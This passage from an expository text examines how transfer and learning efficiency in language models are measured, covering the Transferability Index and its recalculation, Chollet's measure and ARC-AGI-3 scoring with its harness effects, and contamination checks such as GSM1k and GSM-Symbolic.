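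Ceilings also make it harder to compare columns. If a model already adds well but subtracts badly, training on addition can raise its subtraction score a lot, while training on subtraction can barely raise its addition score. Some of the asymmetry in the matrix may have come from this ceiling effect. Two sources in the same column are safer to compare because they share a target, a starting score and a maximum.

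### The Transferability Index

By 2025, developers were training many language models intensively on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether the gains carried over to other subjects. They sorted twelve benchmarks into three groups of four:

- *Mathematics:* the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American school competition, and two wider collections, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.
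- *Other reasoning:* science questions (GPQA-Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and healthcare examinations (HeadQA).
- *Non-reasoning:* questions in a conversation about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and recognising made-up claims (HaluEval).

For each group g, they averaged the relative gains over the base model, the model before the extra training:

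ΔR_g = average of (score after training − base score) / base score

The *Transferability Index* for other reasoning is then

TI_other = 100 × ΔR_other / ΔR_maths

and TI_non replaces ΔR_other with the average for the non-reasoning benchmarks. If mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and the other reasoning scores by 10%, TI_other is 20. A negative index means that performance outside mathematics fell while mathematics improved.

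Huan and colleagues audited more than 20 models with published weights and list the index for 15 of them, nine trained by supervised fine-tuning and six by reinforcement learning. On the non-reasoning benchmarks, all nine supervised models had a negative index, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models had a positive one. The difference was much less clear on other reasoning benchmarks. Eight of the nine supervised models had a positive index, and all eight scored higher than SimpleRL-7B, a reinforcement-learning model that scored 10.0.

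The models also differed in their base models and training data, so the audit alone cannot show that the training method caused the differences in their results. Some of the indices also rest on small changes in very low scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, the smallest model, had one of the highest indices on the non-reasoning benchmarks, 104.5, which seems to show complete transfer. The index was that high because the model's CoQA score rose from 0.3% to 1.3%, which counts as a relative gain of 333%, and its HaluEval score rose from 1.1% to 2.1%. The model still got almost everything wrong on both tests, and its scores on the other two benchmarks fell.

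The base version of the same model scored zero on both AIME exams, so the relative gain on them is undefined. The published index matches a calculation that excludes those two benchmarks.

### The controlled comparison, recalculated

To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One version learned from solutions written in the larger model's "think" mode, with long reasoning, and another from solutions written in its "no-think" mode. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

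These are the scores on the other reasoning benchmarks:

| | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | ACPBench | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6 | 29.7 | 10.7 | 37.6 |
| Supervised, no-think | 48.7 | 23.5 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, think | 55.9 | 21.9 | 68.6 | 34.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.7 | 40.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 |

The reinforcement-learning model scored highest of the three on every benchmark except ACPBench, where it trailed slightly. Yet its published TI_other is only 79.6, compared with 741.5 for the no-think model.

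Readers can recalculate the index from the scores. For the no-think model, the relative gains are 14% on GPQA, −21% on LiveCodeBench, 548% on ACPBench and −7% on HeadQA, an average of 134%. Its average relative gain in mathematics was 18%. The index is the ratio of these averages, 134/18, expressed as a percentage, or about 740. The table shows the results using unrounded gains, with and without ACPBench.

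| | Average gain in mathematics | TI_other, published | TI_other, recalculated | TI_other without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no-think | 18% | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |
| Supervised, think | 157% | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 176% | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |

Removing one benchmark reverses the index's ranking of the three models, and the new ranking matches the scores. On the other three benchmarks, the average score changed by −0.9 percentage points for the no-think model, +0.9 for the think model and +9.5 for the reinforcement learning model.

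Several of the published figures in the 2025 version do not match the scores beside them. The think model's index of 68.6 equals its ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. The reinforcement-learning model's published index is 79.6, but its scores give 83.9. The published averages on these benchmarks are 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model and 45.2 for the no-think model, but the individual scores average 51.0 and 44.1. None of these differences explains the reversal, because the formula does give 741.5.

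The main cause is the base model's score of 10.7% on ACPBench. Dividing a gain of about 55 to 59 points by 10.7 gives more than 500%, which far outweighs the results on the other three benchmarks. The questions were multiple-choice, and random guessing would score higher than 10.7% if there were nine options or fewer. The base model was probably failing to answer in the expected format, and all three kinds of training fixed that. If so, the gain is weak evidence of transfer from mathematics to planning.

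General-Reasoner, another pair of models built on Qwen3-14B-Base, has the same problem. The published index is 262.9 for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 147.7 for the one trained with supervised fine-tuning. Recalculating the index from the scores without ACPBench gives 31.5 and −9.3, respectively.

A small gain in mathematics also distorts the index, because the index divides by that gain. On the non-reasoning benchmarks, the no-think model lost 45% of its base scores on average and the think model lost 65%. Yet the no-think model has the lower TI_non, −250 compared with −41, because it gained much less in mathematics. The index therefore ranks these two models in the wrong order for forgetting.

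Defining relative gain differently does not solve the problem. Sorkhei and colleagues divided the gain by the score after pretraining instead of the score without it, so no gain can exceed 100%. With that definition and all four benchmarks, the no-think model's TI_other falls to 137, still well above the 71 for reinforcement learning. The small gain in mathematics still inflates it.

A paper that reports a Transferability Index should give the raw scores, the gain in mathematics, and the index with each benchmark left out in turn. If leaving out one benchmark changes the sign or the ranking, the index reflects that benchmark more than the model. Researchers should also decide before training how to treat benchmarks with base scores close to zero or below chance.

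The recalculation supports Huan and colleagues' main conclusion that reinforcement learning transferred better in this experiment. Their evidence from the non-reasoning benchmarks is also fairly robust. Removing CoQA, which had a base score of only 10.0%, lowers the TI_non for reinforcement learning from 29 to 5, but both supervised models remain far below zero.

### Whether the training method decides

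The original comparison changed both the kind of training signal and the author of the solutions at once. A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, attributes the better transfer to *on-policy* training, in which a model learns from text it has written itself. Reinforcement learning normally works this way, but supervised fine-tuning can too, and the ICML version reports that on-policy training was the key whether the signal came from rewards or from examples.

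The length of training may also have affected the result. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that during supervised fine-tuning on long written reasoning, performance in other domains first fell, then recovered and improved. Huan and colleagues trained their supervised models for one and a half passes through the data. If performance had not yet recovered by then, a single measurement would underestimate the models' eventual transfer, just as testing the fresh Breakout agent only at 200 games would give a misleading result.

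Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) repeated the comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems and two base models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Reinforcement learning improved both models in mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions, even though their training data were identical. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma did worse on every task outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning and beat the reinforcement-learning models on GPQA-Diamond. Both models were fine-tuned on solutions from a Qwen model, which may explain why fine-tuning harmed Qwen less.

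The number of attempts also affected the result. Cheng and colleagues compared the share of problems a model solved in one attempt with the share it solved at least once in 1,024. After reinforcement learning, the first figure often rose while the second fell, especially in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, both rates rose for Qwen, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. For Gemma on the same task, the one-attempt rate fell and the 1,024-attempt rate rose, so whether training helped depends on how many attempts the claim allows.

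To find out what had changed, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after reinforcement learning, and used a language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Most of the later solutions used a strategy the base model had also used on that question, but 12.7% did not. They argue that reinforcement learning makes a model favour strategies that worked on the training problems, which helps on a new task if the same strategies work there and hurts if the task needs strategies the model now seldom uses. Their mathematical version of the argument uses a much simplified model, but it predicts the mixture of gains and losses they observed.

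### Transfer by topic and by method

If shared strategies explain transfer, training on one problem could help with a problem on a different subject yet do little for another on the same subject. *Breaking Barriers* offers some support for this. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning in familiar and unfamiliar domains, and also trained models on single domains. Training helped most on new tasks that required similar reasoning patterns, and the benefits mostly did not extend to a wide range of new domains.

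Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, tested the idea more directly in October 2026. They built 2,000 problems in four groups of 500 by crossing two topics with two methods:

| | Probability | Combinatorics (counting arrangements) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant reasoning: find something that stays the same while everything else changes | Group 1 | Group 2 |
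| Double counting: count the same things in two ways and equate the results | Group 3 | Group 4 |

To test transfer to group 1, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on worked solutions from group 2, which shares group 1's method, and another copy on worked solutions from group 3, which shares group 1's topic. They then tested both copies on all 500 problems in group 1, grading only the final answers. They repeated this with each group as the target.

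The rotation keeps general differences between the groups from being mistaken for an effect of method. If group 2 had clearer solutions than group 3, for example, training on it would look better for reasons unrelated to method. Each group serves once as the source that shares the target's method and once as the source that shares its topic, so an advantage that a group has for every target cancels in the average.

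The researchers ran the experiment on five base models with 4 to 8 billion weights, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They also built a second set of 800 problems, combining both number theory and geometry with each of two other methods. One method was to count the unwanted cases and subtract them from the total. The other was the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, at least one box holds at least two objects).

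Averaging over the seeds left 40 comparisons, one for each of five models on each of four targets in each of the two sets. Training on the same method gave better results in all 40. Its average advantage was 10.8 percentage points in the first set and 14.3 in the second. In the first set, the advantage ranged from 2.8 to 27.9 points.

In the first set, training on the same method improved on the untrained model in 19 of 20 cases, so its advantage was not just that it did less harm. Training on the same topic also helped four of the five models, but by less. It lowered the fifth model's score by an average of 6.3 points, while training on the same method raised that model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by 9.9.

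These comparisons avoid the main faults of the Babbage and Davinci matrix and the Transferability Index. Each compares two sources on the same target with the same base model, so both copies of the model have the same room to improve. The result is a difference, so there is no small denominator to distort it. The ceiling becomes a problem again only if someone ranks the five models by the size of the advantage.

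The 40 wins come from eight groups of problems and the same five models, so they amount to fewer than 40 independent pieces of evidence. A language model wrote the problems, and the researchers kept only those for which three other models agreed on the method. Ordinary mathematics problems often mix methods, so the contrast may be weaker for them. Solutions that share a method may also share phrases and layout, which the rotation does not rule out.

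Similar wording, at least, cannot explain why training on problems with the same method transferred more, because the same-topic problems were worded more like the targets. In the second set, the average embedding similarity between a target problem and its nearest match in the training data was 0.73 for the same topic and 0.54 for the same method. A measure of shared words gave 0.31 and 0.12. Choosing training data by either measure would have selected the source that transferred less.

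## Measuring how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar task

Effective data transferred and the Transferability Index both measure transfer from a particular kind of earlier training, such as English text or mathematics. Some broader claims about transfer concern how quickly a system can learn a task that nobody prepared it for. Researchers can test such a claim by counting the examples or actions a system needs and comparing that number with what people need. The best-known tests of this kind come from AI researcher François Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

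### Skill, prior knowledge and experience

Chollet argued that a high score on a task shows skill but not intelligence, because developers can build knowledge of the task into a program, or train it on so much data that few situations are still new to it. For example, a program with a table of the best move in every position of noughts and crosses never loses, but it cannot learn any other game. A child might learn to play just as well in an afternoon, and would then get the same results despite starting with far less knowledge of the game.

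Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. The paper also describes how much novelty different systems can handle:

- *No generalisation:* the developers know every situation in advance, as with the noughts-and-crosses table.
- *Local generalisation:* the system handles new cases of a familiar task, such as fresh photographs of cats and dogs.
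- *Broad generalisation:* the system handles a wide family of related tasks, including situations its developers did not foresee. One example is a household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
- *Extreme generalisation:* the system handles new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met before. In 2019, Chollet's only examples were people and possibly some other animals.

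A situation can also be new to a system but not to its developers, who may have prepared the system for it. In *developer-aware generalisation*, the situation is new to both.

### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

The value is a weight for how much the task and the required level of skill matter. The other three quantities measure information. Each is a share of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

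- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of that program that is still missing for someone who has the shortest program that fits the training data. It is high when the training data reveal little about the situations in the test.
- *Prior knowledge* is the share the system already has before it starts on the task.
- *Experience* is the share the system receives during training. It counts only information that is relevant and new to the system, so seeing the same example twice adds nothing.

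The full version also averages over the different sequences of training data that a system might receive.

Suppose two systems reach the required skill level on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first had prior knowledge of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The second had prior knowledge of 0.5 and experience of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The first system counts as three times as intelligent on this task, although both reached the same skill level.

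Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can compute a task's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program for it. Researchers also can't directly measure how much information about a task a trained network already contains, and they have to choose which tasks to include and how to weight them. The formula is still useful for designing a test because it shows what the test has to hold constant.

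### The first two ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper introduced such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. The tasks limit the prior knowledge needed to basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, and limit experience to a handful of examples. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

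*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how scores rose. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and an annual contest. The 2020 contest winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024, the best score reached 53.5% with the help of test-time training, in which a network keeps training on the few examples in each task.

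ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with tasks that combine several rules. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%, with computing costs of $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Commercial models were ahead by December 2025, when ARC Prize (2025) listed 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto) reported more than 90% on both tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The best contest entry of 2026 scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 without internet access, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

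Some of that improvement may be the kind of skill Chollet said developers can buy. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful ones, repeating this millions of times. The Foundation believes that leading models have had such practice, whether or not their developers intended it. The Foundation's test prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think did not mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each number stood for, but the model matched them correctly in its written reasoning. It had therefore very probably seen ARC data in training. How much this raised its score is unknown.

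### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container and another pours paint, then use both to copy a picture in the corner of the screen.

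The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent exploring. Thinking between moves does not count. For each level that an AI system completes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human reference is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. It would score 25% with 20 actions and 69% with 12.

The launch version capped the ratio at 1, so a system gained nothing by beating the human reference. The April 2026 version raises the cap to 1.15 to give some credit for doing so. Its text gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the capped ratio, which would allow 132%. The score for a whole game is still capped at 100%.

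Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. If an AI matches the human reference on the first three levels but takes twice as many actions on the last two, its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 0.25 × 9)/15 = 55%. If it never finished the fourth level, it would score 6/15 = 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

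For each game, the human reference comes from ten members of the public who played it for the first time at a test centre in San Francisco. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the reference at launch was the second-best of the ten. In the April version, it is the "upper median" of everyone who completed a level, which is the third-best if four or five people completed it.

This change alone can alter a score considerably. Suppose four people complete a level in 8, 10, 14 and 20 actions, and an AI takes 20. The AI scores 25% under the launch rule, which compares it with 10 actions, and 49% under the April rule, which compares it with 14. Anyone comparing scores from different months should check which rule produced each one.

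To save money, the Foundation also stops a system once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. In the example, the AI that took 100 actions would be stopped at 50 and score zero. The Foundation calls the effect of this limit negligible because such slow play earns almost no credit. That is true for the level itself, but players have to complete the levels in order. A system that explored slowly at first and then played well would also lose the later levels, which carry the most weight.

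### Scores from March to December 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch, 0.5%, and three other leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Nine months later, the highest score was 100%. The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

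| Month | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

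The early failures were partly a problem of transfer, because what a model had learned about other games sometimes made it worse at a new one. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the Foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often noticed what a single action did but failed to work out how the whole game functioned. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout and looked for a ball and paddle, although the game was about combinations of keys.

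By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote down the rules of each game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves.

### What the two harnesses do

The table has two columns of scores because the result depends heavily on the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its inputs, stores its notes or memory, and executes its actions. A game can take hundreds of moves, and each move requires a new request to the model, so the harness determines what information the model still has from earlier moves.

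The *Standard harness* carries forward only the notes the model selects. It discards the rest of the model's reasoning after each move, so the model may have to work out the same rule again. The *Provider Adapter* keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders cannot read. It also condenses the older parts of a long conversation (compaction).

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both, at several levels of reasoning effort. The costs are for the whole run, rounded to the nearest $100:

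| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer moves, but it made little difference with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. Every score with the adapter is close to 100%, so a ceiling effect may be hiding some of the benefit of reasoning.

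Constantin also criticises a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which spread widely when Astra was released. Only Astra had the adapter. With the Standard harness, the difference between the models is 55 points rather than 92. OpenAI had already run Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, and Sol's score rose to 38.3%. Astra's 99.9% is about 62 points higher than that, although OpenAI's setup may not have matched the later adapter exactly.

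These figures also show that the title of Constantin's article overstates the case, because both the model and the harness contributed to the 99.9%. Keeping the reasoning added about 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, but replacing Sol with Astra added more than either, whichever harness was used.

### Which claim each score supports

A score with the Standard harness is evidence of how models compare when given the same simple interface. Claude Fable 5.2 led on that measure in December. But the same interface may suit some models better than others. In July, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 30.2% to 7.8% in the official results, but Sol moved ahead when OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning between moves. There was also a dispute over whether the Foundation had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

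A score with the Provider Adapter is evidence of what a model can do with the tools its developer offers customers. The claim would be that *GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, with the Provider Adapter, scores 99.9% relative to first-time human players on the Foundation's semi-private games*. Using the adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, because people do not forget their reasoning after every move. Scores with the adapter are less suitable for ranking companies, because each company's adapter may work differently.

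Chollet accepted such settings in July if they were general-purpose, available to all customers and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He still ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create a "potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

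The cost matters because both scores measure efficiency only in actions. The semi-private set contains 55 games, so Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per game. Astra learned the games in about as few actions as the human reference, but at more than fifteen times the cost. The Foundation recognises that data, time, computing power and risk are also resources, but chose to measure actions because they can be counted the same way for people and machines.

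### A harness built by hand

The Foundation objects to specialised harnesses because of an experiment it ran before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses around existing models for three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let a model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. This saved space, because each screen has 4,096 cells and a complete record would soon exceed the amount of text the model could process.

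On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concluded that specialised harnesses help on games their designers know but not on unfamiliar ones.

The two scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they first appear, because the three target games were ls20, ft09 and vc33, and *ARC-AGI-3* does not make clear why TR87 should count as a known game. If the designers had not seen TR87, the 97.1% would be a success on an unfamiliar game. The result still shows that one average can hide both near-perfect play and complete failure, and that the format of the games was not what stopped Opus 4.6 from playing TR87.

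The line between a harness and a model also moves over time. The Foundation's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps. Outside researchers first applied the technique to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. Memory may be following the same path. Alexis Fox, one of the researchers who built the Duke harness, and co-authors won first place for papers in the 2026 contest. Their method gives a model a complete record of the game and lets it search that record with code.

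### The squared penalty

Squaring the ratio makes slow learning look much worse. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human reference scores 25% rather than 50%. The Foundation replies that 50% would be too generous, because the score would then hardly distinguish near-human play from much less efficient play.

Squaring also exaggerates progress near the bottom of the scale. If a system goes from 40 actions to 20 on a level where the human reference is 10, its score doubles on an unsquared scale, from 25% to 50%, but quadruples on the official one, from 6% to 25%. Part of the steep rise during 2026 may therefore come from the scoring rule. Squaring cannot explain most of the rise, because a system can reach the high nineties only by completing nearly every level about as efficiently as the human reference.

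Low and middling scores are harder to interpret because systems that differ greatly in how much they learn can score almost the same. A score of 7.8% could come from a system that completes every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the reference. A system that matches the reference on the first level of each five-level game but never completes the second would score 6.7%. A report should therefore give the share of levels completed as well as the score.

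### The choice of human reference

The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. This means many testers did not finish. Alberto's statement that people "reliably" score above 90% does not follow from the Foundation's claim.

The reference for each level is also stricter than "median" suggests, because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. If only four of the ten people complete it, the reference is the third-best result of all ten. The Foundation chose this reference to reflect strong but representative play and to be less sensitive to one exceptional player than the best result would be. Comparing AI with an average person would require a lower reference, which would raise the AI scores.

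The testers' pay could have the opposite effect. They earned $5 for each game they solved and no bonus for using few actions. If each move had cost them money, they might have explored more carefully and set a reference that was harder to match.

### Practice on similar games

The most serious doubt is whether the games were unfamiliar to the models. A developer could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them, as the Foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. The model might then need few actions in a new game because it had already taken an enormous number in training. Chollet's formula would count that training as prior knowledge and give a lower result, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken in the new game.

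As a precaution, the Foundation published only 25 games, kept 110 private and made the private ones different from the public ones. It does not report scores on public games, because a program that replays human moves can get 100% on them. Official scores are for general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for the test.

It also treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test is a practical substitute for the shortest programs in Chollet's formula, but it is lenient. If the two solutions are equally long and already as short as possible, a joint program can be half their combined length only if the second game adds almost nothing to the first. Games that share a third of their logic would therefore pass.

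These precautions don't show what a commercial model practised during training. The Foundation says it discounts gains from direct targeting "to the extent possible", but it cannot inspect the training data. Testing also requires sending half of the private games through the companies' own systems, which carries a small risk of leaks. Whether the 2026 scores refute a forecast like the third version of Marcus's claim therefore depends partly on whether these games count as unfamiliar.

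Contest entries are built for the benchmark under strict limits on computing power, so their scores show how well developers can prepare a system for a known kind of game. The official leaderboard is meant to measure a different ability, developer-aware generalisation. In a preview contest in 2025, the best system built for these games scored 12.58% on three hidden ones. In 2026, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The two scores are not directly comparable because the games and rules had changed.

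## Testing language models whose training data are unknown

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model was trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, or on material like that in almost any other test. Researchers therefore write new test items, change old ones so that memorised answers no longer help, use dates to judge which items could have been in the training data, or study other models whose training data they know.

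Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The 1,319 test problems and their answers have been public since then, so any later model may have trained on them.

### Newly written twins of an old test

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new problem that took a given number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. Someone else solved the problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers differed. They also discarded problems until the answers were about as large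 as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with larger numbers.

A twin of a benchmark, such as GSM1k for GSM8K, is useful only if it is as hard as the original. In one check, people saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. In another, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. The researchers also tested models from before GSM8K existed and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. However, one of these models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its scores were too low to reveal a difference in difficulty.

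Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The scores of the leading models of 2024 hardly changed. GPT-4o fell from 93.1% to 92.9%, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 82.4%. Phi-2 fell from 56.6% to 50.4% but still solved half of the problems it could not have seen, so even the models whose scores fell most had not simply memorised answers.

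GSM1k controls for exact copies of the GSM8k test, but not for practice on the same kind of problem. A model trained on many similar problems would do well on both tests, so a small drop from GSM8k to GSM1k shows in-distribution generalisation at most. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, so it gives weaker evidence about models trained after that date.

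### Separating memorisation from difficulty

A lower score on new problems could mean that the model had memorised the old ones or that the new ones are harder. Comparing two models with almost the same GSM8K score is one way to separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues tested two such models with a standard prompt containing worked examples from GSM8K and an alternative prompt containing examples from elsewhere.

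| | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (problems solved in 15 minutes) | 4.07 | 4.36 | +0.29 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard prompt | 76.0% | 75.0% | −1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, standard prompt | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, alternative prompt | 74.2% | 75.9% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, alternative prompt | 77.4% | 75.1% | −2.3 |

If the new problems were harder, people would probably have solved fewer of them, and GPT-3.5-turbo would have lost about as much as Llama. With the standard prompt, Llama lost about 5 points more than GPT-3.5-turbo, which difficulty does not explain. Llama's training had therefore probably prepared it for GSM8K in particular.

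The estimate is rough, with a 95% margin of about 5 points either way if the four scores are treated as independent. The human control had only 14 people, so it could also have missed a 10% difference in difficulty. With the alternative prompt, the gap between the models is 4 points, which on its own could be chance.

The prompt affects the raw drop even more. Llama lost 6.2 points with one prompt and 2.3 with the other, so the choice of prompt alone could more than double the reported drop. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL is an extreme case. It scored 19% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76% with the alternative. On the new problems, it did 3 points better with the standard prompt and 6 points worse with the alternative. The 19% score was probably low because the model wrote answers in a form that the marking program did not recognise.

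### Looking for signs of memorisation

A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how predictable each model found the GSM8K test set:

average log probability per character = (1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | the text before xᵢ)

Here c is the number of characters and each xᵢ is a token. Dividing by c allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Models that assigned the test a higher probability per character tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

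Some models were exceptions to this pattern. Of all the models, Mixtral-8x22B predicted the test's text least well and its instruction-tuned version predicted it best, yet their scores fell by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL lost 7.2 points although it predicted the text fairly poorly. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the grades gave it information about the correct reasoning without exposing it to the questions. Developers can also fit a model to a test by collecting similar problems for training, or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best on the test, and a search for copied questions would not detect any of this.

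### Altered versions of known problems

Changing an old problem takes less work than writing a new one. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates in which names and numbers are variables. A program filled in each template 50 times, giving 5,000 problems. The steps of the solution stay the same, but a memorised answer is usually wrong.

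Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the 100 originals and 82.1% on the variants, while GPT-4o scored 95.0% and 94.9%. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was above the middle of the range of scores on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not reason logically. Individual scores from the paper should be treated with caution, because one entry in its results table may be a copying error. The table lists the same variant score, 74.6%, for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals.

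With only 100 originals, a score of 88% has a margin of about 6 points either way. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and fitted this equation to each one's answers:

logit(probability of a right answer) = a + b · v + u

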